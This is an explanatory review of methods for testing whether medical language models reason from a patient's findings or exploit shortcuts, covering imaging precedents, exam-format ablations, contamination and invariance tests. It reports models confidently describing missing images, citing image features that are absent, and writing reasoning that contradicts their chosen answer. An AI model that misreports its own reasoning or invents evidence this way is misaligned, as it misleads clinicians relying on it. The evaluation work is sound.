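# Testing whether a medical language model reasons about a case or matches surface cues

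## What counts as clinical reasoning and what counts as a shortcut

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It answers questions by generating text one fragment at a time. The term "medical language model" covers both models trained on medical text and general-purpose models, such as the GPT series, that developers adapt to clinical work. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of how such models reason, uses the term in this broad sense. Developers usually report a model's abilities as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MedQA, one of the most widely used benchmarks, takes multiple-choice questions from the medical licensing examinations of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most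 likely diagnosis or the best next step. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before or with the answer. Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to do this at length.

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly by using the findings that determine the diagnosis, or by using a cue that tends to accompany that answer in the questions. It gets the same score either way. To tell the two apart, an evaluator first needs an account of good diagnosis. The obvious source is how physicians diagnose, though their practice is less orderly than textbooks describe.

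### How clinicians diagnose

*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) traces the study of diagnosis to the 1970s, when Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched physicians and students interview standardized patients while thinking aloud. The physicians formed one or a few diagnostic hypotheses early in the encounter, then gathered information to confirm or refute them, which psychologists call the hypothetico-deductive method. The students used the same method but formed worse hypotheses, so the method does not explain why experts are good at diagnosis. Success on one case also did not predict success on another, even within a single specialty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning is a general skill a doctor either has or lacks.

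Some doubted that clinicians were testing hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes the evaluation specialist Christine McGuire, who argued in 1985 that a diagnosis that "pops" into a clinician's head within moments looks more like pattern-matching than a hypothesis.

Later research moved from the reasoning process to the knowledge behind it. On one influential account, clinicians store each disease as an illness script. *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training* divides a script into enabling conditions (who gets the disease and in what circumstances), the fault (what goes wrong in the body) and consequences (the signs and symptoms). A few findings bring a script to mind, and the clinician then checks for the other features in it. The script also directs the clinician's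 attention, according to *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, so a clinician with a poor script may not look for the finding that would have settled the diagnosis.

The "fault" part of the script covers the disease process. Mechanistic reasoning means reaching a diagnosis by working through the disease process that would produce the patient's findings. Medical students in their first years do this explicitly and slowly, explaining each symptom from physiology because they cannot yet recognise clusters of symptoms. With experience, the chain of causes shrinks into a label, a change that Schmidt and colleagues call encapsulation. Given a patient with bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining) and sepsis, students reasoned step by step from contaminated syringes to the symptoms, while experts just said "sepsis". Indirect measures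 show that experts still draw on the causal knowledge. In a series of experiments that Schmidt and Mamede describe, students who learned a disease's features together with their causes diagnosed it more accurately after a delay than students who learned the features alone, apparently because knowing the mechanism connects the features.

Experts often leave the mechanism out of their explanations, so a model's failure to mention physiology is weak evidence that it isn't reasoning about the case. A fluent account of physiology isn't strong evidence of expert reasoning either, because second-year medical students can write one.

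*Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that experienced clinicians rely on recognition more than on any other strategy, and that a few salient cues are enough to trigger it. Radiologists can detect abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after seeing them for a fifth of a second. That is far too fast for deliberate inference, but nobody considers it malpractice. Recognition fails when the pattern includes the wrong features, which happens to clinicians too. Its reliability depends on what the pattern contains, particularly discriminating findings, which favour one candidate diagnosis over its close competitors. Physicians became more resistant to bias when Mamede and colleagues taught them the features that separate similar-looking diseases.

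A test of a medical model should therefore look for dependence on the wrong cues, rather than for pattern matching in general. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short everyday problems, such as what happens to soup on a table when somebody turns on the stove. People averaged 71%, and changing a single word could lead them to a wrong answer, often in the same places as the models. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) did better than the people but resembled them less. For that reason, and because the problems were not medical, the study is weak evidence of how a frontier model diagnoses. It does weaken the assumption that sensitivity to surface content distinguishes a system from human reasoners.

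### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but does not bear on the diagnosis, so a model that relies on it fails when the data change. The idea comes from general machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

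Test pictures from the same source could not have exposed this, however many there were. If position and shape always go together, a rule based on either one gets the same score, and so does a rule that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only data in which position and shape don't always go together can separate the rules, and an evaluator can make such data by editing the pictures. An edit made to see how the output changes is called a perturbation.

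Suppose a case consists of discriminating findings *d* and other details *s* that have no bearing on the choice between the candidate diagnoses, and write *f*(*d*, *s*) for the model's answer. Dependence on the wrong cues can then appear in two ways:

- The answer changes when only an irrelevant detail changes: *f*(*d*, *s*) ≠ *f*(*d*, *s′*). An edit that should leave the answer alone is an invariance test.
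- The answer stays put when the discriminating findings change to ones that call for a different diagnosis: *f*(*d*, *s*) = *f*(*d′*, *s*). The two versions of the case form a counterfactual case pair.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes after an edit. It should be low on invariance tests and high on counterfactual pairs. An evaluator needs both figures because a model that always answered "pulmonary embolism" would pass every invariance test, and one that answered at random would flip often on the counterfactual pairs.

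A model may keep its answer after a discriminating finding changes because it relies on a shortcut, because it does not know what the finding means, or because the remaining evidence still supports the old diagnosis. If a model passes, the result covers only the cues that the testers chose to edit, and the model may still rely on others.

Deciding which details belong in *s* takes clinical judgement, and no list of forbidden cues works for every case. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical questions that come with images, therefore defines shortcuts separately for each question. A chest tube on a radiograph may be what one question asks about, but on another film it may reveal that somebody has already diagnosed and treated a collapsed lung. Age and sex are clinically necessary in some questions and irrelevant in others.

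Base rates are the hardest to classify. Doctors, like models, rate an elderly patient as more likely to have a disease that is common in the elderly. A base rate can reasonably be treated as evidence when it holds for the patient being assessed, and as a shortcut when it reflects how the dataset was assembled or when the model uses it in place of findings it is supposed to read.

### Two precedents from medical imaging

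Medical imaging had this problem before language models were used in clinics. The two best-known cases involve convolutional neural networks trained to classify images for one narrow task.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

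Zech and colleagues then looked for the reason. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films, and more than nine in ten of the pneumonia films in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network they trained to identify a film's source was right for over 99.9% of the films from each of these two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

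The same network scored only 0.805 on films from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on films from the NIH alone, both lower than its score on the pooled films. This makes sense if the network succeeded partly by sorting films by hospital.

None of this proves that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They fixed the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the institutions. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same institutions and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from those institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia films,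 and internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of the study's five natural comparisons. Still, if the network was not using the hospital to predict pneumonia, it is hard to explain why making the hospital more predictive improved performance at the training institutions and worsened it in Indiana.

The second case dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt and audited models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The training data were more flawed than the pneumonia data because all the positive films came from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. A network could reach a perfect score by telling the datasets apart. According to the University of Washington's Allen School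 (2021), where the team worked, accuracy held up on films from the original source but was "reduced by half" on films from elsewhere. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an image pointed to text markers, the corners of the film and the patient's position, alongside or instead of the lungs. The team created and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, so the problem was not limited to a single training run.

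The team also trained models on a dataset from a single region, expecting it to contain fewer such confusions. These models lost performance on outside films too, which went against the usual advice.

Testing at a new hospital, the standard remedy, cannot catch every shortcut, though both studies show its value. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network meant to detect pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) that instead learns to spot the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere insert chest tubes, so the network might do well at every new site and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Removing the tube from the image would expose the shortcut.

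These cases show that a model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source can be high for the wrong reason. They do not show that language models have the same fault, because Zech's and DeGrave's networks learned one label from data with one glaring flaw, whereas a language model learns from text of every kind. Still, medical exams offer many ways to score well for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues point out that rote learning helps human students on typical multiple-choice exams, and they cite a language model whose accuracy fell to chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from its test.

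### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether a model "really reasons" about a patient may be asking any of three things.

*Dependence* is whether the model's answer depends on the right findings. Researchers can test this by editing the case and seeing whether the answer changes as it should, without reading the model's explanation or looking inside the model.

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately describes what determined the model's answer. An explanation can be medically sound and still omit or misstate those factors.

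The *representation* question is whether the model internally represents the disease, for instance as a clot blocking a vessel in the lung, or only associations between words and diagnoses.

The literature often runs these together. Sim and Chen make a useful start by separating the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads to it), and they found remarkably few studies of the latter in medical models. They sort evaluations into four groups. Conclusion-based ones score the final answer and rationale-based ones judge the written explanation. Mechanistic ones look at internal signals or at how much each input word contributed, and interactive ones question the model as it goes along. ("Mechanistic" here refers to the mechanism of the model. Mechanistic reasoning, as defined above, concerns the mechanism of the disease.)

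These groups classify tests by what the evaluator looks at, which can differ from what the test establishes. Sim and Chen say conclusion-based evaluation gives only high-level insight, which is true of a plain accuracy score. But a counterfactual case pair also uses only final answers, and an evaluator can learn more from it about what the answer depends on than from reading any number of explanations. Sim and Chen also credit several models with built-in interpretability because they print their reasoning, which assumes that the printed reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Their own review gives reason to doubt this, since clinicians who examined DeepSeek-R1 on licensing-style questions found cases where the chain of thought supported one option and the model chose another.

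A yes to one of the three questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. A model could respond correctly to every edit of the findings and still explain itself badly, much as an expert who recognises a disease at a glance may give a tidy reconstruction afterwards. It might not need to explain itself at all. Sim and Chen report that versions of Med-R1, a small medical model that handles images and text, were more accurate when trained without written intermediate steps. A model could also respond correctly to the findings through well-learned associations, without any internal representation of the disease process. Such a model would be safe on familiar presentations but less predictable on unfamiliar ones that its associations don't cover.

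A model can represent a concept without depending on it for its answer, and this is the combination most likely to mislead. Finding a concept inside a model shows only that the information is there. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large imaging models, distinguishes cue encoding from cue reliance. It describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for microscope slides. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's internal features with an AUC of 0.948. After a transformation that suppressed this information, that AUC fell to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Identifying the disease therefore hardly required the hospital information that UNI had encoded.

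A model can also contain the knowledge an evaluator hopes to find without relying mainly on it to answer. Studdiford and Lupyan located neurons in language models that responded to the abstract structure of a problem and others that responded to its particular content. By disturbing each kind, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' human-like answers. If they had stopped after finding the abstract neurons, they could easily have concluded that the models reasoned from structure.

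### A running case

A case written in two versions describes a 58-year-old patient with breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain that worsens on breathing in. Two of the most important of the many possible causes are pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot blocks an artery of the lung, and pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue. Confusing them matters because the clot is treated with anticoagulants and the infection usually with antibiotics.

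| | Embolism version | Pneumonia version |
|---|---|---|
| Age and complaint | 58, pleuritic pain, breathlessness | 58, pleuritic pain, breathlessness |
| Recent history | Surgery two weeks ago | No surgery |
| Legs | One calf swollen and tender | Both calves normal |
| Temperature | Normal | Fever |
| Sputum | None | Purulent (containing pus) |
| Chest radiograph | Clear | Consolidation of one lobe |

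In the embolism version, a single process explains all the findings. Surgery and bed rest slow the blood in the leg veins, a clot forms and the calf swells. Part of the clot breaks off, travels through the heart and lodges in the lung, causing shortness of breath. Where the blockage kills lung tissue, the damage irritates the pleura, the lining of the lung, and causes pleuritic pain, as *Non-invasive imaging in acute and chronic pulmonary embolism* explains. In the pneumonia version, infection causes the fever, fills the air spaces of one lobe with fluid and pus, and inflames the pleura from beneath. The shared symptoms cannot distinguish the two conditions, so the diagnosis depends on the other findings in the table.

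Clinicians have put rough weights on some of these findings. In the Wells score, a bedside tool described in *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, clinical signs of a clot in the leg add 3 points, and surgery or immobilisation within the past four weeks adds 1.5. A total above 4 means embolism is likely. The embolism version reaches 4.5 on these two items alone, while the pneumonia version gets no points for either. Surgery by itself would not distinguish the two conditions well, because it also raises the risk of pneumonia.

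No single finding is decisive for pneumonia either. *Advancements in Pulmonary Embolism Management* reports that consolidation can also appear on the radiograph in embolism. An evaluator who wants to turn the embolism case into pneumonia therefore has to change the findings together. If the evaluator adds consolidation but leaves the swollen calf, the case is ambiguous, and the evaluator can't fault a model for keeping its answer.

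The following details should make no difference to the choice between the two diagnoses:

- the patient's name, and the name of the hospital
- the day of the week, and the make of the X-ray machine
- the order in which the case presents the findings
- ordinary rewording, such as "shortness of breath" for "breathlessness"
- the letter of the correct option, if the case has options
- a remark with no clinical content, for instance that the patient's daughter drove them in
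- the patient's type of health insurance

Edits that look similar can differ in clinical importance. Changing the age from 58 to 61 is neutral, but changing it to 68 adds a point on the revised Geneva score, another bedside tool for embolism, which counts age over 65. A new occupation is usually irrelevant, unless the job involves hours of sitting still, as long-distance lorry driving does. Replacing the surgery with a broken leg in plaster looks like a major edit, but it should not change the diagnosis, because the Wells score counts a fracture or immobilisation the same way as surgery, and the process in the veins is much the same.

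## Checking whether the exam format gives the answer away

Turning the embolism case into a pneumonia case takes clinical judgement, but anyone with access to the model can first run a simpler check. The evaluator removes information that a person would need to answer the questions, then runs them again. If the model keeps most of its original score, that score was not good evidence that the model uses the removed information.

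The baseline for this comparison is blind guessing, which earns 25% on questions with four options, 20% with five and 50% on yes/no questions. Guessing also props up ordinary scores. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

so a model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85% when there are four options.

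### Hiding the question

In the most drastic version, the evaluator shows the model only the answer options, without the case or the question. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four-option questions from MedQA and two other exam collections. Some of the large models scored above 50% with the question hidden, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

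General-knowledge benchmarks show more clearly how a model can answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read the reasoning that some of them wrote. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked what would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three options were things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong. More often, the models worked out what the missing question probably was and answered that. On the science set, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures that the researchers examined.

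Balepur and colleagues conclude that a model's success without the question isn't always a flaw, since reconstructing a question takes knowledge. That is fair for a science quiz but less so for a patient case. Given the options pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, pneumothorax and pericarditis, a model could infer that the patient has sharp chest pain, but it could not infer a swollen calf. If it still picked embolism more often than chance and was right, it would be using something about how people write exams. Either way, a question that a model can answer without the case doesn't test whether it uses the patient's findings, though this doesn't mean that the model ignores the findings when it has them.

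In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues wrote textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. No model could have learned about it, yet models scored well above chance on the questions, most likely because of test-taking skill.

### Removing the image

Many medical benchmarks pair a question with a radiograph, a microscope slide or a photograph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) deleted the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the worst affected. The models often described the missing image confidently and in detail.

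That percentage is a simple ratio of scores, so it includes correct answers from lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 specialist questions with five options, GPT-5.1 got 877 right without images (43.9%) and scored 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 45.5 percentage points above that with images and 23.9 without them, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without them, so it kept less than a third. Both shares are still large for questions meant to test the reading of images.

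Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model (3 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 family) on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model could not receive images, it must have learned patterns that link the benchmark's questions to their answers, much as the pneumonia network learned to tell one hospital's films from another's.

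How the evaluator removes the image matters too. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. A benchmark builder who screens questions this way may therefore keep some that the model can answer without the image.

Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing. The filter also removes questions the models guessed correctly and keeps those whose text points to a wrong answer, so the size of the drop exaggerates how poorly the models use images. B-Clean can still rank models against each other, which is its intended use.

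A Microsoft-led team ran a broader series of six stress tests on benchmarks with images. The cardiologist Eric Topol, a coauthor, announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 and called the models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, "not ready" (Topol, 2026). In the study's preprint, GPT-5 scored 86.6% on 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA* with images and 82.9% without. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks for the team rated the *JAMA* questions as mostly answerable from the text, so the small drop is weak evidence that GPT-5 relied on surface cues.

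The second test avoids this problem by using only *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that need the image. With five answer options, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, OpenAI's o3 scored 61.7% and 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%. Without the image, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as one would want a doctor to do, so it scored only 3.4%.

To find out where the extra 18 points came from, the team replaced the wrong options one by one with other plausible ones. By the fourth replacement, GPT-5's score without the image had dropped to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing, while its score with the image had risen to 90.9%. The original wrong options had evidently been helping it find the answer without the image, and the replacements were presumably easier to rule out by looking at it. Two related edits give weaker evidence. Shuffling the options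 lowered GPT-5's score without the image by 5.7 points, or about ten questions. Changing one wrong option to "unknown" raised its score by 5.2 points. The team suspected it was using elimination as a shortcut, but ruling out one option in five would raise even a random guesser's score from 20% to 25%.

The fifth test replaced the image with one that supported a different option, creating a counterfactual case pair as defined earlier. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, though the team acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The last test was an audit of the models' written explanations, which found correct answers based on image features that weren't there.

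### Removing the options

A multiple-choice exam gives the model a list of possible answers, which a doctor seeing a patient does not have. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, paired multiple-choice questions with free-response versions and found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored an average of 39.4 percentage points lower without the options. Guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that knows none of the answers, so losing the chance to guess cannot explain the whole drop.

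Newer models seem to depend on the options much less. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, gave both models the same 162 questions with and without answer options. Without the options, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.7% to 88.9%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 86.4% to 80.9%.

Because each model answered the same questions twice, the way to judge these differences is question by question. The lists of errors that Bajwa and colleagues published make it possible to reconstruct the pairs:

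| Result on the 162 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 136 | 126 |
| Right only with options | 11 | 14 |
| Right only without options | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong in both formats | 7 | 17 |

Only the two middle rows carry information about the format. Call them *b* and *c*, and the number of questions *n*. The change in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

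√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives a loss of 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 3.4 to a loss of 7.1. For DeepSeek R1, the loss is 5.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 10.8. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than expected by chance. Bajwa and colleagues used a conservative version, which gives *p* = 0.65 for Gemini and 0.07 for DeepSeek.

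Gemini's small loss is about what the guessing formula predicts. These questions have up to ten options, and a model that knows 88.9% of the answers should score about 90.0% by guessing at the rest. Although the overall score changed little, 19 of Gemini's 162 answers changed between right and wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers ran each question only once per format.

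Better models may explain why Bajwa's losses are so much smaller than Singh's, but the questions, the number of options and the grading also differed. A single clinician graded each free answer, and the clinicians classed 17 of Gemini's 18 errors as clinically reasonable answers that did not match the key. Models still have trouble with harder material. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), the best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% on open-ended questions across seven sets of Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory exams. Another model graded the answers. In a sample of 743, it accepted 270 while medical experts accepted 220, so the true average may be lower.

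### Deleting the correct answer

In this test, the evaluator leaves the case unchanged and replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each one, and the test set consisted of the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions.

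| Model | Original, right of 68 | Modified, right of 68 | Net fall in questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of these drops to different models than its table does, but the table's counts add up. Its confidence intervals are less trustworthy because their limits correspond to fractions of 74 questions rather than 68.

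Bedi and colleagues do not give the paired counts either, but we can put bounds on them. Llama-3.3-70B originally got 13 questions wrong, so at most 13 can have changed from wrong to right. Even in that case, with 39 changing from right to wrong, the fall is significant (*p* < 0.001), with an interval of roughly 20 to 57 points. By the same reasoning, o3-mini's fall is significant whatever its paired counts were. DeepSeek-R1's fall is less certain. If six questions changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 0.03. If the counts were seven and one, it gives *p* = 0.07. Bedi and colleagues report a significant decline for every model, but whether DeepSeek-R1's is significant could depend on a single question.

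Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models. A later, much larger test by Lasik and colleagues is consistent with this. They made the same substitution in the Polish exams and forced the models to reply with only a letter, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. On the English version of the final medical exam, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 89.0% to 57.0%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1%, which is worse than guessing among five options, but it still scored 42.6% in Bedi's test, where it reasoned step by step. The questions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the letter-only figures understate what these models can do when they are allowed to reason first.

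Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) repeats this as fact. The claim that the reasoning is the same is the weakest step in the argument. Exam questions usually ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step, which a candidate can settle by comparing the options. Once the correct option is gone, the candidate has to make a different judgement, that the best remaining option isn't good enough. The clinician's review also supports this objection, since it rejected 32 of the 100 questions after the change. Lasik and colleagues selected their questions with an automatic text filter, so their set may include some for which another option is defensible.

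Test writers have long considered "none of the above" an awkward option, and people may find it harder too. Neither team gave its modified questions to physicians, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to models.

The test can still reveal a clinically relevant weakness. Suppose the options in the embolism case are pneumonia, pericarditis, a strained muscle and "none", with embolism removed. A clinician who had made the diagnosis before looking at the options would choose "none" at once, while one who diagnosed by comparing the options might choose pneumonia. A model whose accuracy falls sharply on this test probably diagnoses by comparing options. That is a weakness in settings where nobody supplies a list, but it is not a shortcut in the sense used so far, because the model may still be using the findings to compare the options.

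Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to have physicians answer the same modified questions. The second is to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and measure how often the model wrongly picks it. This second control is necessary because a model may favour the "none" option. When that option replaced the correct answer on the Polish final exam, the accuracy of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to such a bias. On the English version, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

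### Requiring the right answer in every format

A model can score well in each of several formats while getting different questions wrong each time. Cocchieri and colleagues therefore posed every question in seven ways. Besides the standard version, there was one with the correct option always in position D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals, one that asked for the three incorrect options, one with the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options", and one with no options at all. They then calculated two measures:

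- *ReCon* is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all seven formats, whether or not that answer is right.
- *ReAcc* is the share on which it gives the correct answer in all seven.

ReCon and ReAcc are both useful because a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-5-mini scored around 90% in its best formats, but its ReCon was 62.8% and its ReAcc was 58.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.7% and 45.6% on the same two measures. Medical fine-tuning did not make models more reliable.

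ReAcc is a strict standard. A model that made independent errors on 10% of the questions in each format would have a ReAcc of only 0.9⁷, or 48%. ReAcc also cannot exceed the model's score in its worst format, which for GPT-5-mini was 64.1%, so one hard format can account for most of the shortfall. Cocchieri and colleagues call the seven versions semantically equivalent, which is right for changes to lettering and order, but picking out three wrong answers or noticing that the right one is missing is a different task. Evaluators who use ReAcc should also report the score for each format.

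### Checking for questions the model has seen

Every test so far assumes that the model has not seen the question before. But models are trained on text from the internet, where public exam questions are common, so the training data may have included the test and its answer key. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can recall the right answer without reasoning, and may still do so when the image or the answer options are removed. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned something about those particular datasets.

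One way to look for contamination is to compare old exams with new ones. Lasik and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three exam years (2015, 2020 and 2026) and gave six models a quiz designed to detect whether they had seen the wording before. Estimated contamination was mostly below 25%, and it was no lower for 2026 than for the earlier years, even though questions that recent should hardly have been in the training data. The quiz was therefore probably detecting something other than memory, and memory is a poor explanation for the large drops in score when the format changed. But the method only measures exposure to the questions, and a model may have seen the answers elsewhere.

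A surer way is to write new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, MedEvalArena, that automates this. Six models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking) each wrote difficult questions in the style of specialist board exams. The same six then judged every question, and the exam included only those that at least four models rated logically valid and at least four rated medically acceptable. This continued until each model had contributed 50 questions. A search of five public sources of medical questions found no exact or near-duplicate wording.

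The six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the resulting 300 questions, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. These scores are in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro's 90.7% on the public questions that Bajwa and colleagues used. Nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty, but models that relied mainly on memorised questions probably could not do this well on new ones. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and scored 85.6%, so the exam was not trivial.

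MedEvalArena's method of selecting questions probably inflates the models' scores. The judges see the intended answer, and they come from the same six model families that later take the exam. They are more likely to reject a question that most of them get wrong, even if it is a good one. The judges accepted 94.8% of the questions that OpenAI's model wrote but only 46.0% of DeepSeek's, and some of the rejected ones may have been hard rather than bad. Newly written questions can also repeat old content, since a model asked for a board-style question will draw on the many in its training data.

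New questions prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but they don't fix the other problems with the exam format. MedEvalArena's questions still have five options, and language models wrote all of them, perhaps with patterns that other language models can recognise. An evaluator who generates a new exam should test models on the answer options alone, without the questions, before trusting the scores.

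## Changing details that should not change the diagnosis

Invariance tests change only an irrelevant detail, such as the wording or the patient's name, and leave the clinical information intact. They differ in this from the checks on the exam format, which remove part of the question.

### Running the test and measuring the noise

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each case, list the details that should not affect the choice between the candidate diagnoses, as in the earlier list for the embolism case.
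2. Edit one of them at a time. If the name, the wording and the order all change together, nobody can tell which of them caused a flip.
3. Ask clinicians who have not seen the model's output whether the original answer still holds, and drop the case if they say it doesn't.
4. Run the original prompt twice and the edited prompt once, with the same settings, and count the flips in each comparison.

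Step 3 needs several clinicians, because people disagree even about cases that nobody has edited. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students answer simple triage questions about short case descriptions. Their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students also recommended fewer tests and more self-care when GPT-4 had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. The conversion may have hidden or played down some findings, a risk whenever a language model edits a case.

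Step 4 matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose an evaluator has 500 cases. When the evaluator repeats the identical prompt, 20 answers change (4%). When the evaluator paraphrases it, 45 change (9%). The effect of the paraphrase is the difference, 25 answers or about 5 percentage points. Reporting 9% would overstate that effect by nearly a factor of two.

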